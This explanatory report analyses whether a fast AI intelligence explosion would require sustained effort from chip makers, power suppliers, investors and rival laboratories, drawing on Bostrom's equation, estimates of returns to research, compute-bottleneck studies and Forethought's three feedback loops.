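# Does a fast intelligence explosion need sustained effort from many actors?

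## What the claim says and how to test it

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI systems that do AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define it as years of advances compressed into months or less. Nobody has observed one. The question matters now because the companies that train the most capable AI systems, known as frontier developers or laboratories, have begun to give those systems research work. Anthropic, one of them, reports that AI systems wrote more than 80% of its approved code in May 2026, and that by August they completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though newer systems are likely approaching it.

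The claim is that a fast intelligence explosion would need many actors to sustain their efforts at the same time. AI laboratories depend on other firms to make their chips, generate their electricity, invest in them and buy their products, and they use ideas that rival researchers publish. People who take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously disagree about whether all this effort would have to continue. A single laboratory whose AI systems could do the research might be able to complete the process on the chips it already has.

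### Good's argument and Bostrom's equation

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

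This argument goes from one design to the next without accounting for who builds the machine, who pays for it or how long construction takes.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, wrote the argument as an equation in which outsiders do appear:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom calls the equation merely qualitative until someone specifies how to measure the terms. It still shows that a system may improve quickly either because it has become easy to improve or because the effort going into it grows faster than the difficulty does.

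That effort has three possible origins, and Bostrom adds them together:

O = O(system) + O(project) + O(world)

The AI contributes whatever it can do to improve itself or design its successor. The project, which today would be a laboratory, contributes the work of its own staff. The world contributes advances made elsewhere, such as in chip making or computer science, that the project can use. The world usually has much more research capability than any one project, but it can still contribute less than the project does because most outside researchers are not working on the project's system.

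At the start, the AI contributes little to its own improvement. Bostrom expects human effort to grow during this phase. Researchers would work harder, the project would hire more of them and buy more computing power, and other powers would "scramble to get in on the game" if the results were public. The *crossover* is his term for the point at which the AI contributes more than the project and the rest of the world combined. After the crossover, each gain in capability adds substantially to the effort behind the next gain.

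Bostrom works through an example in which outside effort is constant and the system's capability doubles every 18 months, which implies that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to capability. He assumes this pattern continues once the AI's own effort counts. If *c* is outside effort and *I* is the AI's capability, which also stands for its effort, the rate of improvement is then proportional to (c + I) × I. From the crossover, where I equals c, the next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18, and capability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months.

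He does not ask what happens if the outsiders stop, but it can be calculated from his equation. If they stop at the crossover, *c* drops out and the rate becomes I × I. The next doubling then takes about 13 months and the thousandfold gain about 26, so the explosion still happens, about eight months late. If they stop earlier, when the AI contributes only a tenth as much as they do, reaching the same final level takes nearly 22 years instead of a little over five. In this model, outside effort is close to indispensable well before the crossover, but losing it after the crossover delays the explosion only by months.

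These figures come from a toy model that overstates how well a lone laboratory would do. Bostrom based the 18-month doubling on Moore's law (the long-run fall in the price of computing) combined with advances in software, so the assumed fall in recalcitrance already includes decades of work by the chip industry. Removing outsiders from the numerator still leaves their work in the denominator. Also, if rival laboratories automate their research at about the same time, the world's contribution rises along with the AI's, and one system may take much longer to reach the crossover, however quickly it improves.

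### What "fast", "sustained" and "collective" mean

A *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. The current debate is mostly about moderate takeoffs in his sense. This report therefore uses "fast" the way Chan and colleagues define an explosion, to mean that progress that would have taken years at the earlier pace happens within months or less.

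Which objections apply depends on how fast the takeoff is supposed to be. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, dismisses as absurd the idea that AI research could go from clearly sub-human to obviously super-human systems in days or hours, arguing that scientific and engineering projects do not run on such timescales. That may well be right, but it barely applies to a takeoff that lasts nine months.

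Effort is *sustained* if it has to continue throughout the takeoff, rather than being made once beforehand. A nine-month takeoff can require at most nine months of sustained effort from outsiders. Anyone who thinks outsiders must keep up their effort for years is either counting the years before the takeoff or assuming a slower one.

Effort is *collective* if it comes from several independent parties outside the laboratory and the acceleration would fail, or slow to roughly the ordinary pace, without them.

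### Three confusions to avoid

Much of the evidence for the claim concerns the effort needed to reach automated AI research. That effort is enormous. According to Chan and colleagues, frontier companies are deploying more capital, as a share of US output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program combined. But the effort needed to reach that threshold doesn't show how much is needed to continue past it. Writers who think one laboratory would be enough often assume the earlier effort without discussing it much. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, imagines roughly 100 million automated researchers working in a single laboratory. He gets that number by assuming fleets of tens of millions of AI chips by 2027, which somebody must first make, house and pay for.

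Growth of inputs is also easily confused with upkeep. Growth means having more chips, money or people than before, while upkeep means only keeping the existing chips, power supply and staff working. A laboratory that never installs another chip still uses electricity, replaces failed parts and pays wages. If upkeep counts as sustained collective effort, the claim is true of every business that uses electricity and has little to do with AI. The version worth arguing about concerns growth. Upkeep still matters because whoever can cut off the power can stop the work, even if the work needs no new inputs.

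Finally, many actors can contribute to an explosion without coordinating. A chip maker sells to laboratories to make money, an investor buys shares in the hope of a return, and a rival laboratory speeds up because it does not want to come second. They may even wish each other ill. So even if an explosion did depend on many of them, it would not necessarily depend on their cooperation or be fragile in the way a treaty is. Agreement may matter more for stopping an explosion, because where one investor can replace another, a single withdrawal changes little, and a halt would require many investors to withdraw together.

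### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the case for the claim is this:

1. Fast gains need growing inputs.
2. Many parties outside any one laboratory supply those inputs.
3. Those parties respond slowly and can stop.

Therefore a fast intelligence explosion needs their sustained effort.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* makes nearly the whole argument. It argues that an AI trying to grow rapidly would need vast computing resources, energy to run them, maintenance, raw materials, factories, and lawyers to obtain permits. Assembling all this would take many years or even decades. New technology would also require physical experiments, which more computation could not speed up. The essay adds that there would probably be little spare hardware, because researchers with a promising system would already be using nearly all the hardware they could get.

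Much of that list, however, describes what an AI would need to overpower governments, the scenario being criticized. Becoming better at AI research may require far less. Aschenbrenner stresses that for the feedback to begin, AI has to automate the job of an AI researcher, who reads papers, thinks of experiments, runs them on a computer and interprets the results. It does not have to automate robotics or laboratory biology. If he is right, factories and permits limit how soon an explosion would change the physical economy, but have much less effect on whether AI systems improve quickly.

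The premise that fast gains need growing inputs is the most contested of the three. Bostrom gives two reasons to doubt it. The AI can itself supply the growing effort, and there may be an *overhang*, an existing resource that the system can exploit only once it reaches human level. One of his examples is written knowledge. A machine that learned to read with understanding could absorb a great library in weeks. This example now looks weak, because developers have trained their systems on internet text from early on. Chan and colleagues also report that, after 2028, new internet data will probably arrive too slowly to keep AI improving even at today's pace. Bostrom's other main example, hardware, has held up better. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level in AI research at running costs like today's, one frontier developer's computing capacity could sustain the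 equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ. It is unclear whether so many researchers could make good use of a fixed stock of chips.

The premise about outside suppliers is hard to dispute today, because no frontier developer makes everything it uses. It is still unclear how many of its suppliers a developer could lose or replace before the work suffered.

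The last premise joins two properties that lead to different conclusions. If an explosion needs more chips every month and chip makers take years to expand, the explosion will be slow, however persistent the chip makers are. Their *continued willingness* decides whether a fast explosion occurs only if they can respond quickly enough to supply one and are also free to stop. How quickly suppliers can respond depends on what the laboratory needs. Bostrom points out that a project can rent existing computing power at once through cloud services, whereas building new factories normally takes several years. Chan and colleagues likewise contrast software improvements, which a developer can use in its research almost immediately, with hardware improvements, which take years of manufacturing and construction. A takeoff lasting some months could thus use other people's existing chips and deliveries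 ordered long before, but hardly anything from a factory that nobody had started to build.

The claim holds if fast progress requires more of at least one input, many outsiders supply that input, and they could supply it in time but might not. To refute the claim, one would have to show that at least one of these three premises fails for each of chips, power, money, ideas and real-world use. This is a good reason to examine the inputs separately.

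### Best shots, weakest links and sums

How many actors matter also depends on how their efforts combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) discusses this for public goods, which benefit a whole community whoever provides them. Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount available was the *sum* of what each member contributed, but Hirshleifer described two other rules. Under the *weakest-link* rule, the smallest contribution sets the amount for everybody, as in a chain where each person is responsible for one link. Under the *best-shot* rule, the largest contribution sets it, which Hirshleifer associated with cases where there is a single prize of overwhelming importance and any one person's effort might win it.

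If three contributors provide 2, 5 and 9 units, the total is 16 under the summed rule, 2 under the weakest-link rule and 9 under the best-shot rule. If the largest contributor gives nothing, the total drops to 7 under the summed rule and 5 under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, it drops to zero if any of the three gives nothing.

The assignments below are starting hypotheses. They extend Hirshleifer's rules to an intelligence explosion, although he was not writing about AI.

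| How efforts combine | Plausible case in AI | If one contributor stops |
|---|---|---|
| Best shot | Finding the methods that let AI research speed itself up | Little changes, unless the leader stops; then the runner-up gets there later |
| Weakest link | Producing and powering new chips, where every stage is necessary | New supply stops until someone replaces the missing stage |
| Sum | Investment, revenue from customers, the pool of published ideas | Progress slows roughly in line with the share lost |

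If the decisive step is a best shot, having many laboratories raises the chance that one succeeds and probably brings the date forward, but the successful laboratory does not need the others to keep trying. In chip production, by contrast, a handful of firms might each hold a near-veto, so an explosion that needed new chips would need every one of them. Even then, a laboratory that already had a large stock of chips could keep working for a while after the supply of new ones stopped.

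One of Hirshleifer's results applies less well to AI. He showed that people underprovide a public good more under the best-shot rule, and less under the weakest-link rule, than they do when contributions are summed. But much of the reward for winning in AI would go to the winner, which gives each competitor a reason to try that contributors to a public good lack. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from his paper that laboratories will leave the work to one another.

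### The isolated laboratory

A thought experiment helps separate what an explosion needs from what merely accompanies AI development today. In it, a frontier developer keeps its current chips, power and cash, but after some date receives no new chips, investment, outside ideas or customers. This *isolated laboratory* still has to pay for upkeep, and its only remaining source of growth is its own research.

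If this laboratory could compress years of AI progress into months, a fast explosion would not need sustained growth in effort from many actors, and the claim would fail in its interesting form. If it could not, that alone would not establish the claim, because the obstacle might be something no outsider can supply, such as the time a long training run takes. The next step would be to restore the lost inputs one at a time and see which one made the faster progress possible and how many parties had to provide it.

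The date of isolation makes a large difference. A laboratory cut off today would have to finish automating its own research before any explosion could begin. One cut off on the day its AI systems could do all of that research would already have done the hardest part, so it is the fairer test of what the takeoff itself requires. Without investors or customers, either laboratory would eventually run out of cash, so a slow explosion would end in bankruptcy, though a fast one might finish first.

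No company is likely to be in exactly this position, and no experiment has come close to reproducing it, so the evidence is indirect. It includes estimates of the returns to research effort (called *r*), records of how much laboratories gain from one another's work, and the time it takes to build chip plants and power stations.

There are three main positions in the debate. The first is that a single developer could be enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who analysed the returns on reinvested cognitive work in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), has long defended this possibility. Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, and the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* follows one leading fictional company. The second position, held by the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), and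 others, is that progress will stay distributed because useful innovations come from too many places for one project to outpace the rest of the world. The research organisation Forethought takes a third, conditional position in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. It describes three feedback loops that could drive an explosion, only one of which works through software alone, and holds that the number of actors involved depends on which loop is strong enough. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines the software loop on a constant amount of hardware. This is close to the situation of the isolated laboratory, which has also lost its investors, its customers and everyone else's ideas.

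## Whether one laboratory could accelerate on the chips it has

The case for collective effort starts from the premise that fast gains need growing inputs. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe a situation in which that premise is false, which they call *self-sustaining acceleration*. In this situation, AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities even though human labour, computing power and every other outside input stay at their present level. A laboratory in that position must maintain its inputs but need not increase them. If a laboratory cannot reach that position, it needs more of some input from outside to keep accelerating. Evidence that self-sustaining acceleration is possible is therefore evidence against the premise, and vice versa.

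*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI development with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When the number is above 1, each small improvement leads to larger improvements in later systems. In this model, progress can be rapid without this amplification, and amplification can begin before anybody sees progress accelerate. A laboratory's recent progress, whether quick or steady, is therefore weak evidence about whether it could accelerate on its own.

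### A laboratory cut off today

Cunningham and colleagues start from a standard economic model of innovation, in which researchers improve algorithms and the existing stock of algorithms makes the next improvement easier or harder to find. With the number of researchers fixed, growth speeds up only if a 1% larger stock of ideas raises the rate of discovery by more than 1%. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the increase is well below 1%, so steady progress there has required more and more researchers.

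AI adds a second route, because better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of those two effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% better algorithms raise capability by 0.5%, and that 1% more capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.8%. The loop then contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the stock of existing ideas contributes another 0.5, the total is 0.9 and progress fades, whereas it would accelerate at a total of 1.1.

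Any of these responses could change. AI systems might lack judgement about which research is worth doing, or the laboratory might run short of data or of computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also expect "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of the work more than others. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a system and AI can improve only one of them, then even eliminating that process's cost saves only half the total. Some algorithms also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

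Their calibration asks whether the loops are strong enough now. Progress in capabilities sustains its own acceleration if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, which corresponds to a response of 6.5. The remaining term must then exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point has to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

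The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that its models make them four times as productive. Even if that were accurate and the older model had given them no help, the gain would be about 9% per point. For the acceleration to sustain itself, productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough but are getting stronger.

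The conclusion is sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress, for which the paper lists published estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If the tenfold figure is right and nothing else changes, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7% per point, which the 9% would clear. Other corrections would make the threshold harder to clear. The fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and research inputs may be growing much faster than the calibration assumes, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the paper's nine authors, have since called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They think an acceleration could fizzle out for several reasons, but that nobody can rule out a long and rapid one.

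A laboratory cut off today would probably slow down. Its stock of chips would immediately stop growing, and that growth matters a good deal. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent AI progress has come from using more compute and half from better software.

### A laboratory cut off after full automation

The calculation is different for a laboratory whose AI systems can already do all of its research. Chan and colleagues model it with a measure of software quality, A, and an amount of effective research labour, E. Two further numbers describe how research behaves. λ (lambda) is how strongly the pace of discovery responds to labour. At λ = 1, twice the labour gives twice the pace, and at lower values researchers increasingly duplicate one another's work. β (beta) is how quickly ideas become harder to find as software improves.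 The rate at which software quality rises is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

While people do the research, E grows only when laboratories hire. After full automation, better software provides more labour. An improvement that halves the computing power an AI researcher uses lets the same chips run twice as many. An improvement in training efficiency gives the laboratory abler researchers instead of more of them, and Chan and colleagues assume, while admitting that the step is questionable, that effective labour again rises in proportion. In both cases

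E = kA

where k is a constant that depends on how many chips the laboratory has. Substituting this into the first equation and dividing by A gives the proportional growth rate of software quality:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β), where c = k^λ

Whether progress accelerates depends on the ratio r = λ/β, known as the returns to research effort. As software improves, the growth rate rises if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. If r is exactly 1, the additional labour just offsets the growing difficulty and the growth rate stays constant.

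Chan and colleagues base their estimate of millions of automated researchers on two figures. They estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten either way.

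To see how quickly progress might accelerate, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three subfields of AI. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is about the current pace. The second then takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. After eight or nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, so a year of software progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

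The five-week figure covers software progress alone. If growth in compute accounts for half of today's progress, as Forethought assumes, a laboratory with fixed chips and software progress at ten times today's rate would advance five times as fast as the field does now. It would make a year's worth of total progress in about ten weeks, which would still be an intelligence explosion by the usual definition.

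The equation cannot hold indefinitely, because its doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into less than 19 months. Chan and colleagues point out that some problems can't be solved until others are, and that chips run at a finite speed. They also note that economists have tested models of this kind on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates at issue here. The first few doublings are therefore much more credible than the later ones.

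### How well anyone knows r

The estimates behind the example come from Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their central values of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists r as 1.89 for language models, with a 90% credible interval of 1.07 to 3.21, and 1.26 for computer vision, with an interval of 0.73 to 2.09. The interval for the remaining subfield is 0.38 to 2.71. Only the interval for language models, the most relevant of the three, lies entirely above 1. The same list includes a separate estimate of 0.83 for computer chess. Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments would be the best way to improve it.

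The true r could be lower for a laboratory on fixed chips, for several reasons. Software and compute grew together over the years the estimates cover, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have depended on the extra compute. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains at high levels of training compute and relatively small ones at low levels. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example. Suppose capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and the quality of the algorithms, A. With T fixed at 100, improving A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but further improvements in algorithms add nothing until the laboratory gets more chips. The example is not meant to describe how AI actually works. They claim only that progress has favoured large scales enough to make the usual assumption wrong.

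The average λ of 1.40 may be another symptom. Taken literally, it means doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of discovery by about 2.6, as if researchers never got in each other's way. Tadepalli caps λ at 1 in his own model. Setting λ to 1 while keeping r the same extends the 17 months to about 23.

Other considerations point towards a higher r. Chan and colleagues note that most estimates cover only the initial stage of training and leave out later improvements, such as software that lets an AI use tools or further training on particular skills. The model also treats a more capable researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones. If even a huge number of mediocre researchers could not replace one genius, gains in capability would add more research labour than the model allows.

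Some errors could make estimates of r either too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measure research labour by counting the people who published papers in a field. A narrow definition of the field leaves out some people who contributed to it, while a broad one includes some who didn't. Either distorts r if the number of people counted grew at a different rate from the number who contributed. Existing estimates also measure how efficiently AI systems can be trained, but the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how efficiently they can be run.

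The starting pace is also uncertain, and the timetable scales directly with it. Forethought estimated that software efficiency takes about six months to double, based on estimates of about eight months for training language models and 3.6 months for the cost of running them. If the first doubling takes six months, the timetable lengthens from 17 months to 23. But the example leaves out any jump in pace when millions of automated researchers first start work, which could make the first doubling much shorter.

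### How much outside growth a low r would require

Suppose r is below 1. The model can then show how much help the laboratory would need. Chan and colleagues do not make this calculation, which is an extension of their equations. Let X be an outside input that multiplies automated research labour, such as additional chips for running AI researchers:

E = kAX

The growth rate of software quality becomes c × A^(λ−β) × X^λ. To keep it constant, the growth of X has to cancel the slowdown from A. In terms of proportional growth rates, this means

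(λ − β) × growth of A + λ × growth of X = 0

and therefore

growth of X = (1/r − 1) × growth of A

At r = 0.7, the outside input X must grow 43% as fast as software quality, so if software quality doubles every 4.5 months, X must double about every 10.5 months. At r = 1 or more, X doesn't need to grow.

| r | Where the value comes from | To hold the pace, X must double every | Time to tenfold pace without outside growth |
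|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | Low end of the widest interval in Ho and Whitfill | 2.8 months | Never |
| 0.70 | Illustration | 10.5 months | Never |
| 0.83 | Computer chess | 22 months | Never |
| 1.07 | Efficiency estimate in Tadepalli | No growth needed | About 7 years |
| 1.26 | Computer vision | No growth needed | About 2 years |
| 1.39 | Average in Chan and colleagues | No growth needed | 17 months |
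| 1.89 | Language models | No growth needed | 9 months |

A laboratory can accelerate without growing inputs from anyone only if r is above 1, and if r is just above 1, the acceleration is slow. In the last column, where β is 1.01 and the initial doubling time is 4.5 months, a laboratory with r = 1.07 takes about seven years to reach a pace that one with r = 1.89 reaches in nine months.

If r is slightly below 1, a laboratory needs outside growth in computing capacity to hold its pace, but the amount is modest by the industry's standards. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. A laboratory that kept the same share of that capacity could hold its pace with r as low as about 0.61.

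Speeding up is much harder. For a laboratory with r = 0.7 to match the 17-month timetable, X would have to grow about 65-fold if the low r came from a high β, or more than 300-fold if it came from a low λ. At the industry's recent rate, X would grow about fivefold in that time. So if r is well below 1 and the laboratory gets no large initial boost, sustained effort by outsiders would produce steady progress, but any realistic amount of it seems unlikely to produce a fast explosion.

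### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

The model leaves out the computing power that researchers use to test their ideas. With a fixed stock of chips, a laboratory can multiply its researchers through better software, but its computing power for experiments stays the same. If good ideas are useless until somebody tests them at scale, the extra researchers will have to wait for chips.

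Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour and compute can replace each other. Economists call this the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, a laboratory short of compute can make up for it with more research labour, for example by designing its experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits what the other can achieve.

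If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is the familiar one that r exceed 1. If σ is below 1, even unlimited labour produces only a limited amount of research, so progress can keep accelerating only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, since it would mean that a constant number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

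They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Wages rose over this period while computing became much cheaper. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute and labor are probably good substitutes. Estimated from this response to prices, σ is 2.58, which would allow a software-driven explosion.

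The result reverses when Whitfill and Wu measure experiments differently. As AI systems grow, experiments may need to grow too in order to provide useful information about the largest systems. They therefore replaced research compute with the number of nearly full-scale experiments a company could run. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

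The data are not good enough to show which version is right. Lacking better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always one third of its training compute, a ratio that one news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this could badly distort the second estimate in particular, because it implies that the number of full-scale experiments each company had the compute to run never changed. The staff figures also include people who do no research, and many of the wages are estimated from sources such as job advertisements.

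The pessimistic version is slightly less severe for an isolated laboratory. Its training runs cannot use more chips than it has, so its full-scale experiments stop getting bigger, and the number it can run stays constant instead of falling. Better algorithms do not raise that number, because they increase the effective compute for experiments and for training equally. Learning more from small experiments could help. If a test at one thousandth of full scale reliably predicted the full-scale result, the laboratory could run a thousand such tests with the compute needed for one full-scale experiment. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases, and that automated researchers might find better ways of doing it. Better extrapolation is probably the best hope for a software-driven explosion if experiments and labour are complements.

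### Automating more tasks and running AI more cheaply

Tadepalli objects to a different simplification, the standard model's assumption that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead models research as a range of tasks that must all be done.

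AI can then improve in *capability*, the share of research tasks it can perform, and in *efficiency*, the amount of work it gets out of each unit of computing power on those tasks. Both have to improve quickly enough for the laboratory to accelerate. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. Under Tadepalli's assumption about how well one task can substitute for another, unlimited AI labour on half of all tasks would raise research output at most about sixfold, and on 90% of tasks at most roughly 370-fold. If only capability improves, the laboratory spreads the same computing power over more tasks without gaining more automated researchers.

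Each kind of improvement has its own version of r. Tadepalli estimates r for efficiency by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff, both as continuously compounded annual rates, which gives 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07. For capability, he uses measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of the length of task that AI completes half the time. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Combining the part of this trend that comes from software with the distribution of task lengths gives an r of 3.45. Capability therefore seems to be improving quickly enough for an explosion, while efficiency is barely above the threshold. If r for efficiency were about 6% lower, the model would rule out an explosion.

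To account for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs from ranges that span the published evidence. Both values exceeded 1 in 49% of the sets. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and on historical data that may not apply. He places more weight on the finding that efficiency was the lower of the two values in 80% of the sets. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

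The 49% is also a poor guide to speed, because it counts every case in which progress keeps accelerating, including those where the lower value is only just above 1 and the acceleration would take many years. Tadepalli's baseline rate of efficiency growth is a doubling every nine months, half the starting pace in the 17-month example. His model leaves out compute for experiments, and because some tasks always remain for people, he considers it unsuitable for a laboratory that has fully automated its research. It is more informative about a laboratory cut off before that point, which would have to finish automating its research with the staff and chips it had.

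### A burst that fades

Even if r is below 1, one laboratory might make years of progress in months. Forethought separates two effects. When AI systems first become able to do all the research, the laboratory suddenly has far more researchers, and its progress jumps. Whether progress then accelerates further depends on r.

If r is 0.7, β is still 1.01, and automation immediately makes software progress ten times as fast, the first doubling takes about two weeks instead of 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes 23% longer than the last, so progress slows from the first day. Yet the laboratory completes eight doublings in a little over eight months, compared with three years at the old pace. Progress stays faster than its old pace for nearly a year and a half. This, too, is a calculation from Chan and colleagues' equations, not a forecast they make.

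The size of the initial jump would depend mostly on experiments. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an online essay with almost the same title as the paper by Whitfill and Wu, considers a case in which labour and compute are mild complements, with σ at about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. If labour and compute have equal weight, a tenfold speed-up would take about 800 times as much research labour, which a laboratory could reach by going from thousands of researchers to millions. The limit falls quickly as the inputs become harder to substitute for each other. At σ = 0.5 the limit is a twofold speed-up, and at σ near zero, Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic estimate, there would be no jump at all.

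A shortage of experiments would also shorten the burst. If research effort jumped tenfold and then stayed there because further labour added nothing, each doubling of software quality would roughly halve the pace. The laboratory would make about 15 months of progress in four months before returning to its old speed. The burst would not require new chips, though it is debatable whether it would count as an explosion.

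Chan and colleagues state that a software-driven explosion in their sense requires self-sustaining acceleration. That is compatible with a jump of this kind, in which rising capability lets AI take over more of the research and the feedback loop is briefly strong enough to sustain itself. Such a jump is one of the temporary spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe. The premise that fast gains need growing inputs would then hold only after the jump, when much of the change might already have happened.

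### Seventeen months of upkeep

If r is close to the average that Chan and colleagues use, the isolated laboratory has to keep running for about 17 months. It would depend most on electricity, because it cannot store enough to last a useful length of time. A laboratory with its own generators would need fuel deliveries instead. It could buy spare parts in advance and pay its staff out of its cash. Many laboratories also rent some of their chips, and they can keep using those only if the owner continues the lease.

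Hardware failures would cause a modest delay. If a tenth of the chips failed on the first day and nobody replaced them, the laboratory in the model would lose a tenth of its automated researchers and reach the tenfold pace after about 20 months instead of 17. Losing its customers would free some computing power, since the estimate of 20 million researchers counts chips that now answer customers' questions.

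The laboratory would therefore depend throughout on a few outsiders: a power company or fuel supplier, the operator of any data centre it does not own, and a government that lets it continue. Any one of them could stop the work within days. If the first doubling took nine months instead of 4.5, they would have nearly three years to do so.

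## Whether chip makers and power suppliers must keep expanding

If a laboratory's software research yields too little for progress to accelerate on its existing chips, the laboratory would need more or better chips. AI could help provide both by designing better chips and later building the factories that make them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that an explosion could therefore happen even if software alone were too weak to drive it. But such an explosion would take longer and involve far more companies.

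### Three feedback loops

Forethought distinguishes three loops through which AI could improve AI. In the *software loop*, covered in the previous section, AI improves its own software. In the *chip technology loop*, AI systems take over the semiconductor industry's research and design work, so the same number of factories produces better chips. The industry includes Nvidia, which designs AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC, which manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML, which builds the machines that print circuits onto silicon. In the *chip production loop*, AI and robots do all the work of building and running chip factories, including mining and transporting the raw materials.

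Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI labs can generate the training data themselves. Much of the knowledge in chip research passes from master to apprentice inside companies that do not develop AI, and testing an idea often requires a physical experiment. Factory work requires advanced robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

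The delays lengthen in the same order. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and improvements made after the initial training take much less time. Chip makers have to fit a new technology into their factories and then spend many months producing a useful stock of chips. New factories take years. The faster loops would keep running after the slower ones started, so Forethought expects three kinds of explosion, shown here with its very rough estimates.

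| Kind of explosion | Work that AI must take over | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute | Countries likely to take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All AI research | Months | 50% | 10^12 | United States |
| AI-technology | The above, plus all research on computing hardware | Many months | 75% | 10^18 | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Netherlands |
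| Full-stack | The above, plus all labour in chip production | Years | 90% | 10^23 with energy captured on Earth | The above, plus China, the Gulf states and many others |

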